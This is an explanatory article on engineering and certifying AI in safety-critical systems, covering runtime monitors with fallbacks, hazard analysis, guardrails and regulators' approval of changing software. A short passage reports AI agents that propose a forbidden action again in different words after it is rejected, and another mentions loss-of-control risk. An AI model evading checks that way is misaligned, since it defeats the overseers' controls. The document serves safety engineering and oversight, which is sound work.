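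Isolation of this kind protects the flight control software if the agent crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, but it doesn't protect the aircraft from a bad decision. If Centaur misjudges the other jet's position and requests a turn towards it, even a perfect partition would pass the request on, because it arrives in the right format, at the right time and through a permitted channel. The flight control computers can refuse a turn that would overstress the wings, but a turn gentle enough for them to accept can still end in a collision.

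The Viggen's designers avoided this problem by making sure safe flight never depended on the computer. Saab's 2025 tests kept a version of that rule, since the pilot could take over from the agent. But a pilot is a weaker safeguard than a mechanical control, because the pilot has to notice the mistake and react in time. An uncrewed aircraft would need something else to override the agent, such as a runtime monitor.

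### Saab's own agents

In November 2026 Saab announced that it had developed its own agents. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that one had controlled a Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range. AIN reports that Saab still works with Helsing on Centaur and wants to be able to combine outside agents with its own. But Saab now controls the platform on which its agents and Helsing's might compete. If it rejected an outside agent on safety grounds, its customers would have good reason to ask for the test results.

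The timing of the trials is unclear. AIN reports that Saab had been testing its agents in the air for around two years, which would put the earliest tests in late 2024. Yet Saab described the Centaur flights of May 2025 as the first with AI in a Gripen E. The two years may be a loose figure. Таралеж's *Изкуственият интелект поема контрола над изтребител в Швеция*, an article on a Bulgarian news site, notes that Saab has not published the number, exact dates or individual results of its latest flights.

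Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, nevertheless said the agents were ready for operational use. He thought Sweden's air force and FMV might need months or a few years to adopt them. He was more cautious in Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*, where he said the harder question is how to turn successful flights into a reliable capability that can keep learning.

Saab hopes to make changeable software reliable enough for flight-critical control largely through simulation. According to AIN, a new computing centre lets it run a one-hour test flight a billion times in an hour, compared with 1,200 times on its older computers. At that speed, Saab could simulate in three hours the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Those simulated hours would be evidence only to the extent that the simulator matches real combat, and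 a few published flights are not enough to check that.

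## Can an unpredictable AI component be kept within safe limits?

Engineers can keep an unpredictable AI component within safe limits if a simpler part of the system can recognise danger in time and still has a safe action to take. A slow rover in a corridor meets both conditions, but a robotaxi in a busy street meets them only some of the time. A chatbot may never meet them, because nobody can list all the advice that could do harm.

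### Where to put the AI

AI can help engineers build a critical system, advise the person who operates it, or control it directly.

An AI tool that drafts a hazard analysis doesn't control the machine, but if it leaves out a hazard, the engineers may never build a safeguard against it. *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026) argues that hazard analysis is valuable because of what engineers learn about the system while doing it, and that nobody can judge from the finished document how much they learned. Alexander thinks generative AI might help with such work but urges great caution.

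*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects test results that support this caution. In one study, 64% of a language model's responses contained useful information about hazards. In another, four leading models generated scenarios for HAZOP, a structured way of asking what would happen if a process departed from its design, and only 19% to 37% were valid. Newer models may do better, but Siddique's main concern is that engineers who read an AI's list of hazards first will search less widely themselves.

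Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and the AI finds 50%. If they work separately, and their omissions are unrelated, they find 85% between them. If she reads the AI's list first and then finds only 40% of what it missed, the total is 70%, the same as she would have found without the AI. These figures are invented, and Siddique estimates the effect on engineers' effort without measuring it. But the engineer can easily avoid this risk by finishing her own analysis before asking the AI to look for gaps.

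Certification also relies on independent checks. *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle* (Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2025) names these as one of three principles to preserve. If one model writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can get into both.

Assurers of an AI adviser need to know how often its advice is wrong and how often the person acting on it would notice. A report on the website of the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, warns that operators may have to become supervisors who can diagnose the AI's faults as they emerge.

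Letting AI control a system directly requires the most evidence. Alexander's examples are AI that controls medical treatment or turns spoken instructions into a car's movements. He says these uses would have almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software depends on, and he wants laboratory research, shared standards and specialised safety analysis to come first. The researcher Cummings, quoted in *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), goes further and considers generative AI too dangerous for any safety-critical system.

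Designers can sometimes give AI a useful role in control without making safety depend on it. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, give the example of a car with AI cruise control and a separate collision-avoidance system that uses radar and simple rules. If the cruise control misjudges a gap, the other system brakes. The mistake causes an unnecessary stop, which makes the car less reliable, but it does not cause a crash. Winther and Fredriksen accept that this separation is not always possible, and that AI may be the only realistic option in autonomous driving.

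### Deciding what the AI must not do

Engineers must decide what an AI component's limits are before they can enforce them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method from MIT, suits this task because it doesn't require knowing how the component works inside. Engineers use it to identify accidents that could result from poor control or bad interactions, even when no part is broken. The ONR report similarly recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component.

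An AI agent might control a pump that delivers a strong painkiller. The engineers first name the loss they want to prevent, which is the patient's death, and the hazard that could lead to it, which is an overdose. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. The agent sets the pump's rate, a sensor sends the agent data on the patient's breathing, and a nurse can override the agent.

Next, the engineers ask how each control action could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. For example, a rate increase would be mistimed if the previous one had not yet taken effect. Finally, they look for causes, such as a sensor that keeps sending old readings. They might conclude that the pump should block a second increase within 20 minutes, regardless of why the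 agent requested it.

STPA takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios leading to losses. Engineers would like AI to do some of this work, but in a study that Siddique cites, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI hazard-analysis tools themselves and finds dangers such as a tool emailing its report while errors remain unresolved.

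*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to a much larger problem, the risk that people lose control of the most capable AI systems. It identifies eight hazards and, for each, sets the constraint that the system must not enter that condition. These constraints are useful only if something can enforce them, and that is much harder for an AI system with many uses than for a pump.

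### A monitor with a fallback

The *simplex architecture* enforces a limit by pairing a capable but untrusted controller, such as an AI, with a simple, trusted one. A runtime monitor selects which one controls the machine. The simple controller, or fallback, doesn't need to do the same job. A robotaxi's fallback, for example, might only stop the car, short of the passenger's destination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this architecture as separating capability from authority, since the AI can propose any action but has control only while the monitor allows it.

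The monitor has to switch from the AI to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) illustrates this with a car approaching stopped traffic on a highway. Accelerating does not cause an immediate collision, but it can soon make one unavoidable. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement formally. There must be a set of states in which the fallback always has a safe action that leads to another state in the set. If the system starts in this set and the monitor never lets the AI take it outside, the fallback can always keep the system safe.

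For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle, the fallback needs enough room to stop. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / 2a

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration they produce. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 4 + 33.3 = 37.3 metres.

A monitor set to switch at 37.3 metres may still act too late, because it checks the gap only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the AI can accelerate at 3 m/s². Before the next check, the car could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 38.4 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch if the gap is less than 40.4 metres. If it left the AI in control at 38 metres and the AI accelerated, the car would hit the obstacle at about 19 km/h.

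The monitor also needs an estimate of how well the brakes will work. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the switching distance rises from 40 to 75 metres. A monitor that cannot detect whether the road is wet must always use the longer distance, so on a dry road it will often brake when the AI could have stopped comfortably by itself.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement on a small rover driven by a neural network. The monitor measured distances with a laser sensor (lidar) every 100 milliseconds. As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one cycle. In another test, the rover drove straight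 at an obstacle at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s and stopped without hitting it.

The researchers had to choose smaller safety zones at the sides, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. The safe part of the software also took up two processor cores, leaving less computing power for the network. The trials were short and took place in a laboratory building, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail in service.

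Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that engineers must support for such a design. The monitor must detect a problem and hand over to the fallback before the system becomes unsafe, the fallback must be able to avoid harm, and neither the AI nor the monitor may interfere with the fallback. Partitions like Saab's help support the last claim. Nesti's team likewise isolated the neural network from the safety software on the same computer.

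None of these claims depends on how the AI works, so in principle the AI can keep learning in service. Simplex can therefore combine behavioural generativity with criticality, but the AI can only do what the monitor permits. Even if a car could safely swerve round an obstacle 30 metres away, a monitor that accounts only for braking will have stopped the AI from trying.

Sometimes no safe state is within reach. An aircraft's fallback has to keep the aircraft flying, and a robotaxi's may have to steer it out of a motorway lane before stopping. Other people's actions can also take a system out of its safe set. If a child steps out from behind a van 8 metres ahead, the car in the example can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 31 km/h. To guarantee the child's safety, the car would have to pass every parked van at that speed or slower.

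### When the monitor has to recognise things

The braking formula assumes that something has measured the gap to the obstacle. If the monitor relies on the same neural network as the AI it oversees, both will miss the same pedestrian. *Perception Simplex*, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, has the monitor look for obstacles with lidar and a conventional geometric algorithm instead. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle if

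y ≥ kx + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. The monitor will then detect anything taller than 0.9 metres from 40 metres away, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, is guaranteed to be detected only within 10 metres. Even if the monitor checks continuously, the car from the earlier example can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 35 km/h or less. To guarantee that the car stops for people lying on the road, a carmaker would have to limit it to that speed.

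The geometric detector can detect an object but cannot identify it or determine which lane it is in. Perception Simplex treats everything in view as equally dangerous and responds with a full stop, so it might brake for a car parked in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces this problem by letting the monitor use the AI's lane detection. It brakes fully for obstacles in the vehicle's lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

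Safety standards prohibit the safety layer from relying on unverified information in this way. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection is independent of obstacle detection and only obstacle detection fails. If both fail, protection is weaker. In an invented example, a lane fault has a 20% chance of causing an unsafe plan, an obstacle fault has a 50% chance, and a lane fault has a 40% chance of misleading the monitor. With both faults present, the chance of an unsafe plan is 60% without a monitor, 20% with Perception Simplex and 36% with the new design. The order of these three results follows from the paper's equations.

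The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. The researchers say it also covers obstacles moving away from the car, which makes it useful on motorways with separated traffic. But it does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road, like the woman killed in Tempe. The paper leaves crossing traffic as an open problem.

### Narrowing the conditions

A carmaker can also avoid situations the AI handles badly by restricting the car's operational design domain. In the earlier hypothetical example of the cyclist detector, staying off snowy roads would cut the error rate in the snowy region from about 1.6% to 0.1%, but the cars would lose about 30% of their driving there.

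Nesti's rover shows how an AI component can behave erratically outside the conditions it trained for. Its network normally drove at up to 1 m/s and completed the corridor course smoothly. When the researchers doubled the network's commands to simulate a cyberattack, the rover swung from side to side and came so close to the walls that the monitor limited its speed. They think it swung because the network had never driven that fast in training. The rover still finished the course without an emergency stop.

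An operational design domain can include limits on other people's behaviour as well as on the weather. Bajcsy and Fisac explain that in aircraft collision avoidance, it includes limits on how each aircraft can manoeuvre. If engineers assume that the other aircraft might do almost anything, the system will give way needlessly, but a guarantee based on reasonable behaviour does not cover a pilot who panics.

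Engineers can sometimes change the surroundings instead. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that cars could stay in lane by following a cable in the road, which would take only a few lines of conventional code but would work only on roads with a cable. A restriction also has to be enforceable during a journey. For example, a car that is halfway across a bridge when snow starts to fall needs to detect the change and have a safe way to finish or stop.

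### Proving that a small network is safe

For some small networks, engineers can prove that no input within a stated range will produce a forbidden output. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the right advice for each situation and stored it in lookup tables of several gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers proposed replacing the tables with small neural networks.

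The standard test set has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. A network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, such as a left turn or "clear of conflict". A typical safety property is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

Testing cannot establish such a property, because the five numbers can take too many values to try them all. A verifier instead uses the network's simple structure. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once the verifier fixes which neurons output zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and the verifier can check whether they allow the forbidden advice. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so the verifier has to rule out huge groups of them at once.

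*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses ten such properties, which produce 186 problems across the 45 networks. Researchers' first attempts at these proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Determining how often a network gives bad advice can be harder than determining whether it ever does. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), one of the methods compared ran out of time on every ACAS Xu problem it was given, although others produced bounds on the probability.

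*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for verification at a few thousand neurons and adds that the verifier needs full access to the network's internal numbers. The exact limit depends on the property being verified, but the networks that drive cars or generate text are far larger. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a problem about harmful medical advice from chatbots that involved verifying only a small two-layer classifier, which sorts sentences after a language model has converted them into numbers. A proof about the classifier does not show whether the language model converted the sentences properly.

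Whether two aircraft miss each other depends on a series of decisions and on how both aircraft respond, so proving that each piece of advice is acceptable is not enough. Researchers have proved that aircraft avoid each other under simplified open-source versions of ACAS Xu by analysing the networks and the aircraft's motion together. The *Safety Nets* method combines small networks with lookup tables so that the output always matches the original specification, while keeping most of the memory savings. This is possible only because ACAS Xu has a complete table of correct answers, and a carmaker has no such table for recognising cyclists. A network that must match a table exactly also has no behavioural generativity left.

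### Guardrails on language models

Developers limit language models with layers of *guardrails*. They train the model to refuse some requests, give it written instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, and restrict which tools it can use. Dai and colleagues point out that instructions in a prompt are not enforceable constraints. Penalties during training make bad outputs less likely but do not rule them out. A separate checker can reject an output, but safety then depends on the checker working correctly.

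Safety engineers rank protective measures in a *hierarchy of controls*. The best option is to remove the hazard, and the next best is to replace it with something less dangerous. Barriers and automatic shut-offs come next, then procedures and warnings, and finally protective equipment. Written instructions to a model are similar to procedures. A filter is more like an automatic barrier, except that it may miss something it should block.

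Suppose agents controlling a hospital's painkiller pumps issue 10,000 commands a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of dangerous commands lets one through about every 10 days. If a second filter is equally good and fails independently, one gets through about every 1,000 days. But if the second filter catches only half of what the first misses, because both misread the same drug names, one gets through about every 20 days. If each filter also blocks 1% of harmless commands, nurses have to deal with nearly 200 false alarms a day.

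The hospital could instead fill each pump with less than a lethal dose of the drug. No single command could then cause a fatal overdose, whatever the agent's reasoning. Nurses would have to refill the pumps more often, and a patient might still receive too little pain relief, but this protection does not depend on recognising a bad command. For this reason, engineers prefer to remove hazards through design and add filters for those that remain.

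*GURU* (2026), which uses simplex with several levels of AI agents, cites experience from nuclear plants that the main cause of simultaneous failures is software faults present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use differently designed parts, but a second language model may offer less diversity than it appears to if it learned from much the same text as the first.

Filters work best when engineers can describe the harm precisely. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot suggests putting a bowl in the microwave, the child may choose a metal one. The advice contains no forbidden word, and the danger depends on what the child does next. Bajcsy and Fisac propose filters that predict such consequences, but this was a research proposal, not a tested product.

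Even in a computer system, a gate can enforce a procedure more reliably than it can ensure that an action is correctly interpreted. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents that change cloud-computing infrastructure. The gate can block any change that has not gone through the required checks, but it cannot guarantee that those checks interpreted the change correctly. Monitors on physical systems can have a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors concentrate on collisions and road boundaries. A car could stay within those limits and still accept a route it lacks the charge to finish.

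### Can unsafe agents make up a safe system?

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint et al., 2025) argues that developers should focus less on making each AI agent reliable and more on the system around it. It bases this approach on how industry deals with human error. Airlines know that pilots get tired and distracted, so they train pilots but also design cockpits and procedures to catch mistakes. The paper matches twelve common causes of human error to causes of error in AI agents. Fatigue, for example, corresponds to an agent having more information to consider than it can process.

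Some of the controls the paper proposes are strong. Designers can restrict an agent to a small command language that another program can check, or to tools that reject unreasonable values. Other proposals depend on the AI's own judgement, such as having the agent imagine the consequences of its plan before acting, or having a second agent criticise the plan. The paper also describes agents that reject a forbidden action and later propose it again in different words, which is a good reason not to rely on these checks for anything critical.

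The comparison with people has limits, because copies of one agent can share a mistake that two nurses would be unlikely to both make. Bellay and colleagues also acknowledge that AI agents are often less stable than people, and that a small change in wording can produce a very different action. Their position paper has no experiments, so it gives no figures for how much safer the proposed controls would make a system.

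The claim is well supported for systems like the rover, where a trusted monitor can measure the danger directly and a simple fallback can remove it. It is also plausible for the painkiller pump if the hospital physically limits the dose. For a city robotaxi, it holds for some hazards, such as hitting a parked lorry, but protecting a child who runs into the road still depends partly on learned perception and prediction. For hazards like this, the carmaker has to produce evidence about the AI component itself, including how often it fails to detect a child.

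## How can a system that keeps changing be approved?

Evidence of how often a car fails to detect a child applies only to the software version that produced it. Most regulators therefore approve one version and require a new approval when it changes significantly. A newer method is to approve a limited range of changes in advance, together with the tests each change must pass. The US medical-device regulator already does this, and the EU's AI Act allows something similar. Europe's aviation regulator, however, wants learned components to stay fixed between approvals.

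### Why approval attaches to one version

An aviation authority approves an aircraft design in detail, including its software, and every aircraft of that type must match it. A mechanic can then check that an aircraft is running the approved software, and an accident investigator can find out which program was running during a crash. If the software on two identical aircraft kept learning in service, the aircraft might behave differently a year later, and the authority would not have examined either new version.

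A developer of a learned component has four main options, from least to most freedom: freeze the model after training, retrain it offline and apply for a new approval each time, get approval in advance for a range of changes, or let the model keep learning in service.

Even a frozen model can change when engineers install it. They usually train it on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one. The small computer may store numbers less precisely, so the two copies can disagree in borderline cases. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a definition of what the conversion must preserve. Changing the chip later raises the same problem. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, expects developers to analyse the impact of any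 change to the computer that runs the model, even if the model stays the same.

Retraining offline lets engineers test a new version before anyone depends on it, but it delays improvements. If approval takes a year, a hospital may spend that year using a model with a known weakness even though a better one has been built.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reduces this delay with a *predetermined change control plan*, which a manufacturer submits with its application to sell a device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a version from December 2024. The guidance is not binding,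 but a manufacturer must follow its own plan once FDA authorises it.

Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications states what the manufacturer intends to change.
- The modification protocol states how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

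Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, was an early device with such a plan. FDA authorised it in February 2020, before issuing any guidance on the subject.

Suppose a company sells software that marks chest X-rays showing a possible collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. The authorised version detects 92% of collapsed lungs. The company's plan describes two modifications: retraining on new images to improve detection, and adding support for another manufacturer's X-ray machines.

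The protocol requires the company to test each new version on 600 X-rays of collapsed lungs from hospitals that supplied no training images. Three radiologists must agree on the diagnosis in each case. To pass, the version must have a detection rate whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 90%. It must also do no worse than the authorised version on images from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to move. The protocol requires a similar test on healthy lungs, because software that marked every X-ray as showing a collapsed lung would pass the first test.

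The company retrains the model and gets these results:

| X-rays of collapsed lungs | Detected by authorised version | Detected by new version |
|---|---|---|
| 480 from fixed machines | 444 (92.5%) | 462 (96.3%) |
| 120 from portable machines | 108 (90%) | 96 (80%) |
| All 600 | 552 (92%) | 558 (93%) |

The new version passes the overall test, since the lower end of its confidence interval is about 91%. The same 93% score on only 200 X-rays would have failed, because the lower end would have been about 89%. But the new version misses one in five collapsed lungs in X-rays from portable machines, twice as many as before, so the company cannot release it. The impact assessment should have predicted this kind of problem, since adding many images from fixed machines can make the model worse at interpreting images from portable ones.

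If the company collects more portable images, retrains the model and passes every test, it can release the update without asking the FDA again. It must document the results and tell users what has changed.

Some changes fall outside the plan. Having the software detect lung cancer, or make a diagnosis without a radiologist, would change the device's intended use. The company also could not lower the 90% threshold on its own, because FDA authorised the plan with that threshold. The ordinary rules apply to unplanned changes. Under those rules, the company needs a new application only if the change is significant, so it would not need one to correct a spelling mistake on the screen.

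The method depends on the quality of the tests, because the FDA reviews the plan but normally doesn't review each update before release. A company might retrain the model 20 times and test every version on the same 600 X-rays. A version with a true detection rate of 90% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the overall test by luck. If all 20 versions had that rate and their results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts or requires new test images.

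Small losses can also accumulate. If a plan compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a drop of one percentage point, ten updates could reduce the detection rate from 92% to 82%. A fixed minimum such as 90% prevents this. The reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX found a similar weakness in a rule for evaluating each change separately.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act, in some cases with an outside body. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that they did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

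The Act explicitly allows for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles FDA's plan, but the provider still has to predict the result of the learning well enough to describe it. A provider could reasonably do this for a heart monitor that adjusts one threshold to each patient within fixed limits, but it would be much harder for a large network that could change any of its parameters.

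These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity supply. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. This gives providers a reason not to update old systems, including some that an update would make safer.

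Aircraft and cars are mostly outside these provisions. The Act affects them through their own industries' rules, which is one reason EASA is writing new ones.

### Aviation

EASA's guidance from March 2024 limits how critical a learned component may be and how it may learn. The agency said it would initially accept components trained on labelled examples only if no part of them was at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. For components trained on unlabelled data, it would accept only level D. Developers also can't lower a learned component's level by pointing to other safeguards around it.

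The agency has since drafted formal rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the current proposal does not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers must retrain offline and introduce each new model through a controlled, documented process. They must also monitor the system in service for declining performance.

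EASA has begun to consider more autonomous systems. Its latest draft guidance, released in June (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user may be absent. A system trained by reinforcement learning can stop learning before it enters service. Helsing, for example, used reinforcement learning to train its air-combat agent in simulation, and a developer could freeze such an agent before flight.

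A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is preparing the more detailed engineering standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Under this standard, engineers first train and verify the model, then implement it on the aircraft's computer and verify that its behaviour has not changed.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee dates from 2019. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December. The committee plans to publish a separate analysis of reinforcement learning in June 2027.

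In the United States, the FAA is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on a way to certify a small level D neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow its advice. At first, the FAA plans to approve only "learned" AI, which stays the same after training, and not "learning" AI, which changes in operation. The two regulators disagree about how to develop the rules, but both want to start with frozen models in less critical functions.

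### Road vehicles

Carmakers can already update software remotely, and countries regulate these updates differently. In the United States, a carmaker certifies its own compliance with federal safety standards and does not need federal approval for each update. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and demand a recall, as in the school-bus case. Countries with type approval check a vehicle design before sale. Many of them apply UN Regulation 156, which requires carmakers to record the software versions that affect approved functions and to determine whether an update needs a new or extended approval.

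In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. A manufacturer needs an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, and must show that the automated driving system drives at least as well as a competent human. It must also monitor performance after sale and report the results.

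WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes the secretary of the responsible UN working party, who expected them to take effect in January 2027. The later date is more credible because it comes from a named official.

GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that the rules rely especially on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service. This approach suits a changing product better than a fixed list of track tests, because a company can revise its safety case with each update. But authorities still have to decide how large a change must be before they review the product again. In May 2026, a UN document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs still listed "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects for further work.

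Under one of the two international agreements that contain the new rules, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. If one country's authority let a carmaker treat a major retraining as a minor update, that decision would therefore apply in the other member countries too.

Two voluntary standards offer methods for deciding what to check, though neither gives a company permission to sell or update a car. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components after release as well as during development. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full international standard. UL 4600, now in its third edition, requires developers to keep the safety case consistent with the vehicle as it changes. If a carmaker retrains its pedestrian detector, for example, it must find every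 claim that depended on the old detector and decide whether the evidence still supports it.

### What can a company detect after release?

Approval before release cannot find every fault, so the rules above also depend on evidence from systems in use. How quickly a company finds a fault depends on how often it appears and whether anyone can recognise it.

In a *staged release*, a company first sends an update to a small part of its fleet. This quickly reveals a fault that affects every machine, such as the one that crashed the computers of CrowdStrike's customers. A rare fault takes much longer to find. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate for Waymo, that an update makes cars pass a stopped school bus once in every 1,200 encounters, and that the whole fleet has 2,000 encounters a week. If the company updates 5% of its cars, those cars will meet only 100 stopped buses a week. The company would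 need 36 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, compared with less than two weeks if it updated the whole fleet.

Discovering the fault takes the same number of violations with the small release as with the full one, and in both cases the cars would commit an average of three by the end of the period. The small release reduces the violations committed while the fault is being repaired. If the engineers took another eight weeks to repair it, the full fleet would commit about 13 more violations, while the 5% would probably commit one at most.

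*Rollback*, which means restoring the previous version, can shorten those eight weeks. If the company rolled back the full fleet within a day of discovering the fault, the average number of further violations would fall from 13 to about 0.2. But the company must still detect the fault some other way, and rollback also restores the old version's faults. The car must still work well enough to accept the old software, and the company cannot safely roll it back while it is halfway through a junction.

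*Shadow running* can find some faults before they do any harm. The new version receives live data and decides what it would do, while the old version stays in control. If all the cars in the example ran the new version in shadow, they would have a 95% chance of exposing the school-bus fault in less than two weeks, without driving past a bus. The company would still have to notice the wrong decision among all the harmless differences between the versions, and there would be no difference to notice if both versions failed to see the bus.

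Shadow running is less informative about long manoeuvres. If the new version would change lanes and the old one would not, the car stays in its lane, so nobody sees how other drivers would have reacted. X-ray software doesn't have this problem, because its output cannot change the next patient's image. The hospital can compare the new version's marks with the radiologist's report as soon as the report is ready. If a model predicts whether patients will develop cancer within five years, the hospital cannot fully check its predictions until the five years have passed.

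*Safety performance indicators* test whether the claims in a safety case remain true in service. UL 4600 uses the term for a measurement with a threshold that is linked to a particular claim. A carmaker might claim that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus no more than once in 10,000 encounters. If the true rate were exactly at that limit, the fleet in the example would commit two or more violations in only about 2% of weeks. If the company investigated whenever it saw two or more in a week, it would get about one false alarm a year. With the faulty update, it would have about a 50% chance of an alarm each week.

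The indicator works only if somebody records the violations. A car that does not recognise a school bus will not record passing it illegally, so the company also needs outside information, such as police citations and complaints from schools.

### Should a critical system learn in service?

Engineers who oppose learning in service argue that it leaves no chance to check a new version before people depend on it. They also point out that a deployed system often has no reliable source of right answers. Suppose a hospital model warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the patient early, and the patient recovers without meeting the definition of sepsis. If the model counts that warning as a mistake, it will learn to stop warning about the patients its warnings help most.

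The X-15, an experimental American rocket plane, provides some evidence that adaptation can be dangerous in a highly critical function. One of the three aircraft had a control system that adjusted the strength of its own responses in flight. In November 1967, an electrical disturbance and the pilot's confusion about his heading contributed to a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered, but the aircraft then began to oscillate. The control system failed to weaken its responses as the air became denser, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams. Because the accident had other causes too and the control system used no machine learning, it shows how adaptation can fail but is weak evidence of how often a modern system would.

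Engineers who favour adaptation reply that a frozen model also becomes less safe if the world changes. The best evidence comes from hospitals. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained models to predict kidney injury in patients at US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from nine later years. The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. A doctor who treated everyone above a fixed predicted risk would have treated more and more patients unnecessarily.

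Decay can also be sudden. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off a sepsis model in April 2020 because it was producing spurious alerts after the pandemic changed the mix of patients.

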